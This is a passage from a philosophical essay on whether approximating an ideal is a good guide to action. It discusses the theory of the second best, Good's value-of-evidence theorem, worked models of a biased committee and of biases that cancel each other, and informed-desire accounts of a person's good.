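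Hammerton and Patra think Superset is too narrow to capture approximation reasoning. Suppose an adviser tells a client to put an extra $1,000 into her pension because the government will match it, but she has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, she should contribute the $900. If it instead pays a flat $1,000 bonus only to people who contribute at least $1,000, her $900 earns no bonus and she would do better to keep it. Someone who contributes $900 because it is close to $1,000 is reasoning by approximation, but a $900 contribution is not a superset of a smaller one in any natural sense.

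They also object that Superset turns approximation into a deductive argument, which a single exception would refute. Estlund could answer by restricting the principle to areas where it holds. But to know that it holds in an area, a person would usually need to know how the conditions there produce value, and she could then rank the options directly without asking which resembles the ideal. Hammerton and Patra report that Räikkä, in a later book, concluded from this problem that interpreting people as reasoning by approximation is usually uncharitable.

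### Approximation as probable reasoning

Hammerton and Patra prefer to interpret people as making a bet. They reject the appeal to the theorem, partly because the theorem assumes that value varies smoothly with each quantity. A car's colour does not vary in that way, so the theorem cannot cover Goodin's own example. At best it describes one situation in which approximation would be invalid. They also find Goodin unclear about whether the buyer misjudges which car is closest to the ideal, or judges that correctly and then wrongly infers that the closest car is best.

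Their own account has five steps, which I paraphrase for options ranked against an ideal or against one another:

1. Certain properties are relevant to the value of the options.
2. Judged by these properties, the options stand in certain relations of similarity.
3. These relations, together with beliefs about what each property contributes, yield a ranking.
4. With probability α, the ranking by similarity matches the ranking by value.
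5. So the options that rank higher by similarity are better.

The argument is deductive if α is 1, and like any other reasonable inference from incomplete evidence if α is lower but still fairly high. Weight, for example, is a perfect guide to the price of plain gold coins and small bars, and a good guide to the price of gold jewellery, though fine work can make a light piece expensive. It is nearly useless for ranking by price a newly minted coin, an 1837 sovereign, an intricate modern necklace and a plain bangle that Princess Diana wore on the night she died.

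On this account the argument can fail in five places. A person can choose the wrong properties, be mistaken about which option has them, misjudge the similarities, rank the options wrongly, or rely on a ranking that corresponds only weakly to value. Goodin's buyer misjudges the similarities. Hammerton and Patra count one car as closer to the ideal than another only if it is at least as good in every relevant respect and better in some. The Ford is newer than the Mercedes and has the right colour, but it is less luxurious, so it isn't closer. They advise a buyer who cares most about luxury to drop the other two properties from the list, which leads her to the Mercedes.

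The pills fail at the ranking step, which requires that each property increase value by itself, and so do Lipsey and Lancaster's competitive markets.

This seems a better account of how people actually reason, but it defends approximation only by claiming less for it. It cannot rank options that are each better in some respect, and real choices are often of that kind. It also needs some basis for α. For example, we know that weight is a good guide to the price of jewellery because we have seen many price tags.

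### Closeness in what matters

Schwarz defends approximation differently, by measuring closeness in basic goods that are separable and of which more is always better. Whether the closest option is then the best depends on how we measure distance. Suppose freedom and equality each run from 0 to 10, the unattainable ideal has 10 of both, and a unit of freedom is worth ten times as much as a unit of equality. One society has full freedom and 4 units of equality, and another has 7 units of freedom and full equality. The first is 6 units short of the ideal and the second only 3, but the first is worth 104 and the second 80. If we measured the shortfalls by value instead, the first society would be closer, but "closer" would then just mean "better", and we would learn nothing from the comparison with the ideal. Schwarz's assumptions do imply that one option is better than another if it is nearer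 the ideal in some basic goods and no further away in any, provided that neither overshoots the ideal. Hammerton and Patra allow the same kind of comparison.

Oba (2024), in *Is Approximation of an Ideal Defensible?*, defends approximation as a default policy that we should follow unless we have evidence against it. Oba thinks that Goodin, Estlund and Wiens waver between two warnings. The first, that approximation does not necessarily produce the best attainable result, is true but of almost no use to policymakers. The second, that approximation sometimes fails in ways that are hard to avoid, needs realistic examples to support it, and Oba finds the critics' examples unconvincing. One of them involves mixing red wine with white, which nobody who knows anything about wine would do. Where elements interact, as education, health and employment do in one of Goodin's examples, Oba argues that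 policymakers can treat them as a single unit and improve them together.

A more worrying example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. Ronald Dworkin's theory of justice holds people responsible for their choices, but only when resources are fairly shared. Wolff fears that governments would adopt only the part about responsibility, because it is easier to put into practice, and end up with something like Margaret Thatcher's free-market policies. Oba replies that anyone who understands Dworkin would see that this betrays the theory, which rests on equal concern for everyone. That may be so, but Wolff's worry was about which parts of the ideal are easy to implement, and a minister who understands Dworkin may still be unable to redistribute wealth.

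Oba proposes making reforms gradually, choosing carefully which features to approximate, and judging the policy by a series of reforms instead of any single one. Oba expects repeated steps to lead in the right direction over time, despite occasional setbacks, as long as closeness to the ideal correlates positively with value, even if only weakly. A step that makes things worse might still be worthwhile if it made the ideal easier to reach or taught us something about it.

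The paint factory is a problem for this proposal. If we count how many of the two ideal conditions each policy meets, that number correlates positively with welfare, at about 0.1, because making both reforms is slightly better than making neither. Yet either reform alone leaves the town much worse off. Oba could fairly answer that the town should carry on until it has made both reforms, or change tactics when it foresees a serious failure. But people who reflect can never have unlimited time and complete information, so they will always be somewhere in the middle of the series, where the losses occur.

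### Ideals as long-run targets

An ideal could be a poor guide to the next step and still be worth aiming at in the long run. On what Wiens calls the Target View, reforms should put a society on a path towards eventually realizing the ideal. He thinks the theory of the second best undermines this view less than philosophers have supposed.

Whether the theory of the second best threatens the Target View depends on what its critics take to be missing. Goodin's 1995 article applies the theory when we cannot achieve all of our basic values together. A defender of the Target View can accept this, since part of the purpose of an ideal theory is to say how to balance such values. Others apply it when we cannot copy ideal institutions. The defender can reply that she wants the institutions that best satisfy the ideal principles, whether or not they resemble ideal ones. Goodin's 2012 essay applies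 the theory when a background assumption is false. If a theory of justice assumes that everyone obeys the law and some people do not, all of its prescriptions might need changing. Given Wiens's distinction between assumed and derived conditions, the theorem does not cover this case. To use it against the Target View, a critic would have to show that some ideal principle will remain unsatisfied, which is usually what is in dispute.

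Defenders often fall back on the claim that, even if we never reach the ideal, we do best by getting as close to it as we can. Wiens replies with the same argument, that if a principle remains unsatisfied, the theorem leaves us no reason to expect this. Someone who wants to keep the ideal as a target can then give evidence that it is attainable, which requires studying what keeps the present arrangements in place and which interventions would change them. Or she can show that trying to approximate the ideal would probably lead to the best feasible result. But that requires estimating where the attempt would lead and comparing it with the alternatives, which would tell her which result to aim for without the ideal.

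Nobody will ever have unlimited time, so there can be no evidence that idealized reflection is attainable. We can only compare procedures that people can actually carry out, such as reading two pages or four hundred. The ideal could still be the standard for judging a decision, because a standard need not be something to imitate. Perfect play is the standard for a chess move, but a beginner who copies a grandmaster's first twelve moves may end up in a position he doesn't know how to play.

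### Are the conditions of reflection surface attributes?

Whether Goodin's warning applies to the clinic committee depends on whether information and freedom from bias are like silver paint or are part of what makes a verdict right.

If the right site for the clinic is an independent fact, the two conditions are surface attributes in the relevant sense, because they describe the process and what matters is whether the process finds the right answer. A committee could have more information and be further from that answer, just as a car could have more of the listed features and be less worth buying. The warning therefore applies, but it only gives the council a reason to find out how the two conditions combine before assuming that one helps without the other.

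Goodin's warning also applies on the view that the verdict of ideal reflection defines the right answer, through his point that underlying values can depend on one another. On this view, the conditions of ideal reflection are part of what makes a verdict right, so approximating them looks like approximating the source of value itself, and Schwarz's defence seems available. The defence fails because meeting only some of the conditions confers no partial authority, just as knowing five of the six digits of a combination does not partly open a safe.

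The warning has least force against views that base legitimacy on fair procedure. On such a view, treating the harbour's residents without prejudice helps make the decision legitimate, whichever site the committee chooses. If each kind of fairness counts separately, a fairer hearing is a better one, and the council can improve one kind at a time. This argument does not extend to information, because four hundred pages of it do not make a hearing fair. The kinds of fairness also may not be independent. If the members have already made up their minds, giving the residents equal time to speak might only give the decision authority it does not deserve.

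Someone could also value understanding for its own sake, as Räikkä's socialists value socialism. Reading the four hundred pages would then do some good even if the clinic goes to the wrong district. That good would be a reason to read them, but it would not make the decision any more likely to be right.

We could also avoid the warning by defining information as evidence that the members have understood and weighed fairly, instead of counting pages. More information in this sense could hardly make the decision worse, and the prejudiced committee may not have more of it despite its four hundred pages. But this condition already includes freedom from bias, so the council can no longer improve information without also reducing bias. It can order more pages, but it has no comparable way to order fair weighing. This is probably why people who design real procedures rely on surface attributes,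 and it would also explain why political ideals are so often stated in terms of them.

When we apply Hammerton and Patra's five steps to the committee, the relevant properties are information and freedom from bias. The committee with four hundred pages has more information and is just as biased, so by their test it is closer to the ideal, and the problem is not misjudged similarity, as it was for the car buyer. The doubtful step is the belief that information improves decisions even when the members are prejudiced. It might do so if, for example, the records showed that the harbour had lost every such decision for twenty years, which might make some members notice their own prejudice. But the members could also use the police reports as an excuse for it.

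The council does not have a value for α. It could estimate α roughly by giving committees short or long files on old cases with known results, such as which of two clinics turned out to treat more urgent patients, and seeing which committees choose better. This would not settle questions about what the town should value, because the council has no known results for those.

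## More information without less bias: two worked models

The clinic committee gets its four hundred pages for free, and a well-known theorem seems to show that free evidence cannot make a decision worse. The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. According to the theorem, a person who can look at free evidence before choosing among several acts expects to do at least as well by looking. She expects to do better if there is any chance that the evidence would change her choice.

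### Why free evidence should help

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, proves the theorem by comparing two sums. Let g(k, j) be what act j contributes to her expected utility through the cases in which the evidence turns out to be k. This is the probability of k multiplied by the expected utility of j once she has learned k. If she chooses without looking, she has to take the same act in every case, and the best she can do is

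max_j Σ_k g(k, j).

If she looks first, she can take the best act for each k, which gives

Σ_k max_j g(k, j).

This cannot be smaller, because she could still choose the same act whatever the evidence was. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare looking first to giving each American state the tax regime that suits it best, instead of imposing one on the whole country.

Good's theorem compares having some evidence with having none, but the statistician David Blackwell had already compared more evidence with less in the early 1950s. In Blackwell's sense, one source of evidence is more informative than another if someone could reproduce the second by blurring the first. For anyone who updates correctly, the more informative source is at least as good in every decision she could face. So a committee that met the assumptions of these theorems would do at least as well with four hundred pages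 as with two.

### When the theorem fails

Ahmed and Salow stress that "free" information must take no time and use up no opportunities, as well as cost no money, and reading four hundred pages takes many evenings. Looking must also not change the facts. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and assures Abbott that he knows it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.

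The proof also depends on Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which the probabilities of the states of the world do not depend on what the person does. Richard Jeffrey's theory ranks acts by how good the news of having performed them would be, and Good's theorem fails under it. Suppose an experimenter has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. She offers to let you look inside before you choose. Skyrms argues that if you follow Jeffrey's theory, you will refuse, because you know that you would take both the box and the $1,000 after looking, whatever you saw, and taking both would be evidence that the box is empty.

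Ahmed and Salow give a case in which nobody is biased or careless. A clock without numerals has one hand, which points in one of sixty directions. A person who glances at it can place the hand only to within one step. If it points at 53, her evidence is that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, when it is odd. If the number is even, she becomes equally confident that it is odd. Suppose she can bet on odd or even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if she is right. Without looking she would buy neither bet, but after looking she always buys the losing one. The case assumes that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what their evidence is, which is controversial. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that if evidence can settle facts about the external world, rational inquiry can be biased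 in a way that makes free evidence not worth having. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes.

For the committee, the important assumption is about updating. Skyrms points out that the person in the proof must be certain that she will update by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities she previously assigned on the supposition that the evidence was true. She must also be certain that she will then choose the best act. He imagines a prisoner who is about to have a worm put in her brain that will make her update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. She should avoid experiments. The committee's members are in a similar position, except that they do not know their updating is faulty.

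Not every mistake in updating is dangerous, though. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, reports earlier proofs that a person who underreacts, ending up between her old belief and the correct new one, can never do worse with some evidence than with none. Overreacting can leave a person worse off, as Whitmeyer shows with a bet that pays 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking above 60 per cent confidence. The claim starts at 50 per cent, and a test either refutes it or raises its probability to 56.25 per cent. A correct updater therefore never bets and gets 0. Someone who overreacts and goes up to 62.5 per cent bets whenever the test does not refute the claim, and loses about 1.67 on average.

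She can still do worse with more evidence than with less. Suppose she always moves her probability half as far as she should. If a test will leave the correct probability at either 0 or 75 per cent, she bets exactly when she should, and her expected gain is 5. A more informative test splits the 75 per cent result into two, 62.5 and 87.5 per cent. At 62.5 she now declines a bet she should take, because her own probability reaches only 56.25, and her expected gain falls to 4.58.

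Whitmeyer shows how general this is. Among rules that distort the correct probabilities in some fixed way, Bayes' law is the only one under which more informative evidence is never worse in any decision and is always better in some. So anyone who systematically misreads evidence violates one of these two conditions, and with few exceptions, there is some decision she would make better with less evidence. Like Lipsey and Lancaster's, this is an existence result, and it leaves open whether a person will ever face that decision.

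### A committee that skips one side of the file

Suppose the town's formula gives the clinic to the harbour unless the committee finds the harbour unsuitable. Before opening the file, the members think the harbour is equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable. Each document has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the correct answer, independently of the others. If the committee overrides the formula, the town gains 1 if the harbour is unsuitable and loses 4 if it is suitable. Following the formula is worth 0.

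If the members assign probability p to the harbour being unsuitable, overriding the formula has an expected value of p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. This is positive only when p is above 80 per cent, so without any documents they follow the formula and get 0.

Each document against the harbour multiplies the odds that it is unsuitable by 0.6/0.4, which is 1.5, and each document in its favour divides them by 1.5. A probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. Since 1.5³ is about 3.4 and 1.5⁴ about 5.1, members who update correctly override the formula when the documents against the harbour outnumber those in its favour by at least four. With five documents, this requires all five to be against it. The chance of that is 0.6⁵ = 0.0778 if the harbour is unsuitable and 0.4⁵ = 0.0102 if it is suitable, so the file is worth

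½ × (0.0778 − 4 × 0.0102) = 0.018.

With ten documents, at least seven must be against the harbour to justify rejecting it. The chance of this is 0.382 if the harbour is a bad project and 0.055 if it is a good one, and the expected value of the file is 0.082. As Good's theorem implies, this value never falls as documents are added.

Now suppose that the members ignore every document in the harbour's favour. They need only four against it, however many there are on the other side. A file with four documents on each side should leave them where they started, but it makes them 84 per cent confident that the harbour is unsuitable. With five documents they find their four with probability 0.337 if the harbour is unsuitable and 0.087 if it is suitable, and the file is worth −0.006. With ten documents the chances are 0.945 and 0.618, so

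½ × (0.945 − 4 × 0.618) = −0.763.

Their credulity did little harm when the file held five documents, because they rarely found four against the harbour. In a file of ten, they will usually find four even if the harbour is suitable.

In intermediate cases, a document in the harbour's favour receives a fraction w of its due weight, where w is between 0 and 1.

| Weight given to documents favouring the harbour | No documents | 5 documents | 10 documents | Unlimited documents |
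|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0.018 | 0.082 | 0.5 |
| Half | 0 | −0.006 | −0.016 | −1.5 |
| None | 0 | −0.006 | −0.763 | −1.5 |

In the long run only the average effect of a document matters. If the harbour is suitable, about 40 documents in every hundred will speak against it and 60 in its favour. The members' confidence that it is unsuitable rises with the 40 and falls with the 60, each discounted by w, so it falls overall only if 60w is greater than 40, that is, if w is above two thirds. Above this level, unlimited documents lead the members to the truth and are worth the full 0.5. Below it, the members end up certain that the harbour is unsuitable whatever the facts are. They always override the formula, which is worth ½ × (1 − 4) = −1.5, and they would have rejected that policy before opening the file. So unlimited evidence does not make up for a strong enough bias. (Being told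 outright whether the harbour is suitable would, but that is a different kind of information.)

The two-thirds threshold holds only as the number of documents grows without bound. Members who give the harbour's documents 68 per cent of their due weight decide correctly with ten documents and get 0.082. With two hundred, they are about 0.2 worse off than with none, because their confidence drifts so slowly in the right direction that chance often carries it past 80 per cent. They need nearly four thousand documents before the file is worth having again. People who are almost fair can therefore benefit from a short file or a very long one but be worse off with one in between.

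The harm also depends on which documents the members discount and on the stakes. If they give half weight to the documents on both sides, they underreact, and ten documents are worth 0.020 to them, which is less than they should be worth but better than nothing. If the loss from a wrongful override were only 1, even members who ignored the harbour's documents entirely could never do worse than with no file. They would still do worse with ten documents, worth 0.003, than with one, worth 0.1. Evidence can be worse than nothing only if the bias pushes the members towards an act that they would rightly have rejected at the start.

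Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) presents a model of confirmatory bias with a similar result. The agent at first favours neither of two hypotheses. Once she leans towards one, she misreads each signal against it as a signal in its favour with probability q, and she does not know that she does this. If each signal is right with probability θ, she may become certain of the false hypothesis, even with infinitely many signals, whenever q is above 1 − 1/(2θ). When θ is 60 per cent, this threshold is one in six, and an agent who misreads half of the contrary signals has about a 34 per cent chance of becoming certain of the false hypothesis.

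Misreading evidence is worse than ignoring it, because a misread signal is lost to one side and added to the other. The committee at the threshold effectively loses a third of the harbour's documents, but a misreading rate of one sixth would have the same result.

Rabin and Schrag's agent still guesses right more often than not, so whether evidence hurts her again depends on the stakes. They imagine an investor who hires such an agent to choose between a safe asset and two risky ones, one of which will pay off while the other loses everything. An uninformed agent chooses the safe asset, which preserves the investor's dollar. An agent who can gather evidence for free becomes certain of one risky asset and puts the whole dollar in it. With the figures above, she picks the right one about 66 per cent of the time, so if it returns $1.40 the investor can expect only 93 cents, and he does better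 to give her no incentive to gather evidence.

In both models, information and freedom from bias are complementary, so each helps only when the other is present to some degree. Reducing the committee's bias never makes it worse off. The bias makes the members override the formula when the documents against the harbour lead by less than four, and on average those overrides lose. Raising w removes some of them and leaves the good ones in place. If the council trains the members to be fair before it sends the ten documents, the value goes from 0 to 0 to 0.082, whereas if it sends the documents first, the value goes from 0 to −0.763 to 0.082. The final value is the same, but stopping after the first step does harm only if the documents were sent first.

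### Two biases that cancel

With the polluting paint monopoly, though, either reform alone made the town worse off. Biases can behave like this too. Suppose the council has to decide how much help to send to a flooded region abroad, and the right weight for its people's interests is 10 on some scale. The members care less about people who are far away, which lowers their estimate by 3. They have also seen a touching photograph of one child, which raises it by 2, so they arrive at 9. If the loss from a mistake is the square of its size, so that a mistake twice as large is four times as bad, their loss is 1.

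If a course in critical thinking teaches them to disregard the photograph, their estimate falls to 7 and the cost rises to 9. If a course in impartiality teaches them not to discount distance but the photograph still affects them, the estimate is 12 and the cost is 4. The cost falls to 0 only if they take both courses. The two biases are compensating errors, which partly cancel each other, so removing only one can make the result worse.

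When two biases pull in opposite directions, removing the smaller one always makes the estimate worse. Removing the larger one improves the estimate only if it is more than twice the size of the other. The council's biases are 3 and 2, so neither course helps by itself. If distance had lowered the estimate by 5 instead of 3, the course in impartiality would have reduced the squared error from 9 to 4. Partly removing a bias can also work better than removing it completely. If the members learned to discount distant people by only 2, their estimate would be exactly 10, and any further progress on impartiality would move it away from 10.

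Besharov (2004), in *Second‐Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases*, applies the theory of the second best to a person who decides today how much effort to put into a project that pays off later. She overestimates what her effort will achieve, gives too little weight to the future and feels regret. In a simple version, a student gives next month's exam half the weight she should but believes that studying helps twice as much as it really does. The two errors cancel, so she studies the right amount. If a friend talks her out of her overconfidence, she will study half as much and get a lower grade.

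Besharov's model has three biases but only one decision, so many combinations of biases lead to the right amount of effort. When the biases offset each other, an observer who could measure each one but did not know the right amount would see three faults and no sign that the choice was good. Correcting every known bias can also make the decision worse if there are unknown ones. Besharov admits that it is not obvious what should count as the right choice. Overconfidence is clearly a mistake about the facts, but the person really feels the pain of regret, so ignoring it is more questionable.

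Herold and Netzer (2023), in *Second-best probability weighting*, find the same structure in prospect theory, the leading psychological account of how people choose between gambles. People seem to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and some economists want to correct this, for instance by asking them to imagine picking one ball out of a swimming pool full of balls. People also feel large gains and losses less than proportionately. Suppose a person feels an amount as its square root and is offered a 10 per cent chance of winning 100 with a 90 per cent chance of losing 10. On average this gains 1. If she sees the probabilities correctly, she compares 0.1 × 10 with 0.9 × 3.16 and turns it down. If she takes the 10 per cent for 25 per cent, she compares 2.5 with 2.37 and accepts, so correcting only her view of the probabilities would make her turn down a good gamble. With this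 valuation, replacing the true odds by their square root leads to the right choice for every gamble of this kind. Herold and Netzer show that in general the two distortions offset each other only in part.

Herold and Netzer explain why a person's errors might cancel by appealing to evolution, which can preserve one distortion because that distortion makes up for an earlier one. They cite Jeffrey Ely, who argues that small repairs are much more likely than a complete redesign, so a species can accumulate clumsy fixes forever. Besharov suggests that if people who make better decisions tend to prosper, the decisions we see may be fairly good even though the people are biased.

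These arguments are plausible where bad decisions have consequences for the person who makes them. They seem weaker for the council's view of the flooded region, since the people who suffer from its mistakes live elsewhere and the council will probably never hear about them. Without such consequences, two unrelated biases are as likely to point the same way as opposite ways, and if they point the same way, removing either one helps. So it would be a mistake to leave every bias alone for fear that it might be useful. The model shows that removing a bias is risky when we have some reason to think that another bias developed in response to it, or when the net error is known to be small.

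The clinic committee can safely correct its bias first, because at worst nothing changes. The council with the flooded region has no safe first step unless it can correct both biases together or partly correct one of them. Halving both, for example, would reduce its cost from 1 to a quarter.

### Would a reflector who knew about the bias correct for it?

A natural reply is that people who reflect carefully know they are biased and allow for it. This reply is strong in the clinic model, because the harm depends on members not knowing about their bias. Members who think they weigh evidence correctly expect ten documents to be worth 0.082 but actually get −0.763. If they knew they would ignore the harbour's side, they could leave the file unopened. Good's theorem would not count against this, since it assumes, as Ahmed and Salow note, that people know in advance they will update correctly.

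They could even use the file if they know it holds ten documents. When they remember five against the harbour, the other five must favour it. If they overrode the formula only when they remembered seven or more against it, they would get the full 0.082 without becoming any fairer. This would not work if they gathered the evidence themselves and did not know how many favourable reports they had passed over.

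People who know roughly what their bias is but cannot count what they missed might demand more confidence. Suppose the members, still ignoring the harbour's documents, override the formula only when they feel 95 per cent sure instead of 80. They then need eight documents against the harbour, and a file of ten is worth 0.059. But this precaution only suits files of about that size. If the council keeps it and doubles the file to twenty documents, eight against the harbour are easy to find, and the file is worth −0.68.

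The right correction can change direction. In Rabin and Schrag's model, a person who has always believed a hypothesis is usually too sure of it, but a person who has only recently come to believe it is usually not sure enough, because she spent a long time misreading the evidence for it. An outsider who knew how biased she was, and in what order she had formed her beliefs, could work out how much to trust her. It is harder to see how she could do this herself, because the model assumes that she does not notice her misreadings. Correcting for bias is easier when the bias is obvious and someone else's. In *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources*, Calford and Chakraborty (2022) found that 63 per cent of their subjects made unbiased reports from openly biased signals, while the rest were split between correcting too little and too much.

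The precaution can also turn the clinic model into the other one. Suppose the members demand 95 per cent confidence because they distrust themselves, and then a training course stops them ignoring the harbour's documents. If they still demand 95 per cent, they need at least nine of the ten documents to be against the harbour, and the value of the file falls from 0.059 to 0.020. Their caution and their bias had become compensating errors. If they had instead dropped the caution and kept the bias, the value would be back at −0.763. The rule that reducing bias never hurts holds for the committee only if nothing else in its procedure has adjusted to the bias.

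Awareness helps less with the flooded region. A council that knows the size of both biases can add 3, subtract 2 and arrive at 10. But if it knows only about the photograph, it will correct for that alone and get 7, which is further from 10 than its original estimate of 9. Refusing information would not protect it either, because both biases are already in that original estimate.

The council would not need a list of its biases if it knew that its estimates were usually 1 too low, because it could correct them by adding 1. Weather forecasters can learn how their forecasts tend to err because they see the next day whether it rained. The council would need to compare its past estimates with the weight that distant people's interests really deserve, and if it knew that weight, it would not need to estimate it.

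## Partly idealized versions of a person

Many philosophers would tell the members of that council to consult the people they would be if they knew more and thought more clearly. But a person has to imagine such a self in order to consult it, and the self she imagines will usually be better than she is in some respects and the same in others. Should she listen to it?

### The fully informed self

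The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. Sobel restates Mill's test for a single person, so that one option is better for her than another if she prefers it for its own sake when she is fully acquainted with both and sets moral considerations aside. Sidgwick extended the idea to a whole life. He thought a person's good is what the person would now want if he correctly foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to him.

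Later versions differ in how far they idealize the person. Richard Brandt required only the information available to the person, but she had to confront her desires with it repeatedly, vividly and at suitable moments, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton required much more. His account, quoted in Loeb (1995), identifies a person's good with "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of it and of himself, and made no errors of reasoning. Rosati (1995) calls the imagined figure in such accounts the "Ideal Advisor". Railton's example is a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want him to drink clear liquids instead.

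In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the name "idealizing subjectivism" for a wider family of views, which hold that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. The attitudes may be desires, judgments or commitments. The process may go beyond the added information of Railton's account to include, for instance, more empathy or a long argument between people with different outlooks. The word "because" excludes moral realists, who think the idealized person would only discover value that was already there.

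Part of the appeal of partial idealization is that each step looks like progress. Loeb observes that when someone learns more and comes to want something else, the new desire seems better than the old one, and the improvement seems due to the information. Sobel reports a related argument from David Lewis, that people already give a desire more authority the closer its circumstances are to the ideal. For example, we give more weight to someone's desire to stay in a city after living there for a year than to someone's desire to move there after seeing photographs.

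Most of the examples that support this approximation reasoning involve a desire that rests on a factual mistake. Lonnie wants to feel better, and the only thing wrong with his craving is a mistake about milk. Carlsmith's Alfred wants his puppy to be happy and does not know that it is a robot without feelings. Correcting the mistake gives each of them what he wanted all along. But defenders of idealization also want it to handle cases like Carlsmith's Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and wishes that she did not. No missing fact settles which of her two desires should give way. Carlsmith suspects that idealization appeals to people partly because they mistake hard cases for easy ones like Alfred's.

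### What the bribe would buy

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard argues against Brandt's idea that vivid information makes desires rational. An honest civil servant refuses bribes, but he might stop being honest if he vividly pictured what a bribe would buy. If a vivid grasp of the facts is an improvement, then his desires once he is tempted are closer to what he has reason to want than his honest desires were, which few people would accept.

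One explanation is that he has improved his grasp of only some of the facts. A house by the sea is easy to picture. The harm from corruption is spread over people who wait longer for permits or drive across badly built bridges, and he will never meet most of them. Suppose the bribe attracts him with a force of 6 in the abstract and 10 when he pictures the house, while concern for the victims holds him back with a force of 7 in the abstract and 12 when he pictures them. He refuses if he pictures neither (7 against 6), accepts if he pictures only the house (10 against 7), and refuses again if he pictures both (12 against 10). On these figures, he refuses at every step if he pictures the victims first, just as the clinic committee was safe if it reduced its bias first.

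But his honesty may never have depended on picturing anyone. Perhaps he gave his word when he took the job, and keeping it is easier when he doesn't dwell on the alternative. In that case the second picture may have little effect on him, and he would take the money even when fully informed. A theorist of well-being can accept this result. Mill's test leaves out moral considerations, and Sobel notes that such accounts have traditionally allowed some informed desires to have nothing to do with the person's own good. So the bribe might be good for him and still be wrong to take. Someone who thinks the informed self settles what the man should do all things considered can't give this reply, and it is this use of the idea that Gibbard's example threatens.

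Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), gives a further reason to doubt that vividness is a single scale. The same fact can reach a person through a sentence, a chart or a film, which may move her quite differently, and "perfectly vivid" does not tell us which to use. For example, the photograph of one child from the flooded region raised the council's estimate by 2. In the model this was a bias, but a theorist who values vivid acquaintance might say it was the only time the members grasped what a flood is like. Where the right weight is known, we can say which description is correct. Carlsmith asks what could count as a bias in evaluation if there is no independent truth about value, and why it should be better to decide when calm than when emotional.

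The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out an ambiguity in Brandt's test. On what it calls the democratic interpretation, any desire that survives the therapy counts as rational, whatever the reason it survives. On the elite interpretation, a desire survives only because the person, with the facts in front of her, recognizes that it was already rational. Half a course of therapy could still be useful on the elite interpretation, just as a hurried medical examination can still find a broken bone. On the democratic interpretation, a desire that survives the first half may not survive the rest, and the desires that remain at the halfway point have no special standing. The democratic interpretation also implies that the civil servant's honesty would be irrational merely because a picture got rid of it.

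### An adviser who cares about other things

Both explanations of the civil servant's case assume that information changes only which of his desires wins. Rosati argues that full information would change more than this. Norlin (1995), a review of the article, presents her argument through the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and has no idea how much this hurts them. Her adviser must be empathetic to know fully what it is like for them. But the woman herself may not be, and then the adviser's wishes may not move her. She has no more reason to follow them than a person who hates chocolate has to order a chocolate dessert because some imaginary version of him craves it.

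The argument rests on a premise that many subjectivists share. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire-based accounts to the intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. Murphy (1999) compares the worry to an old complaint about Rawls, that a choice made by imaginary contractors might not bind real people.

*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) offers a possible answer. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with the motives she has now, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu counts those ideals among the person's motives. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder than she is, the empathetic adviser represents one of her own motives after all. This does not help with a woman who has no empathy and doesn't want any.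 Norlin leaves open, as an empirical question, whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted for them.

The argument creates a problem for partial approximation whichever side is right about authority. The models of the committee assumed that a council could adjust information and the members' other qualities one at a time. But if knowing what others feel requires feeling with them, nobody can increase that part of a person's information without changing her sympathies. Someone who tries to give an imagined self only more knowledge will then at some point have to either leave the knowledge incomplete or change what the self cares about.

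The adviser might also come to have little sympathy for the person. Sobel raised a drastic version of this worry in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). We might think that we would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage, and an adviser with vastly greater knowledge and experience might take the same view of an ordinary life. In a milder version, the adviser just knows, vividly, every unkind thing that a woman's friends have ever said behind her back. If the adviser is also unusually forgiving, she will know that nearly everyone talks this way and advise the woman to keep her friends. If she has an ordinary person's pride, she may become bitter and advise the woman to drop them. Most friendships probably survive because people, though easily hurt, don't know what would hurt them. Their ignorance compensates for their touchiness, so an adviser who had only the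 touchiness would be a poor guide.

Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. Choosing between ice creams does not usually change a person's tastes. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to let die, and only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer one. Norlin thinks this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Sobel's 1994 article adds a reason to take the difficulty seriously. The limits that idealization removes, in a phrase that Murphy quotes, "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a person may care about her choice of career partly because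 she has only one life.

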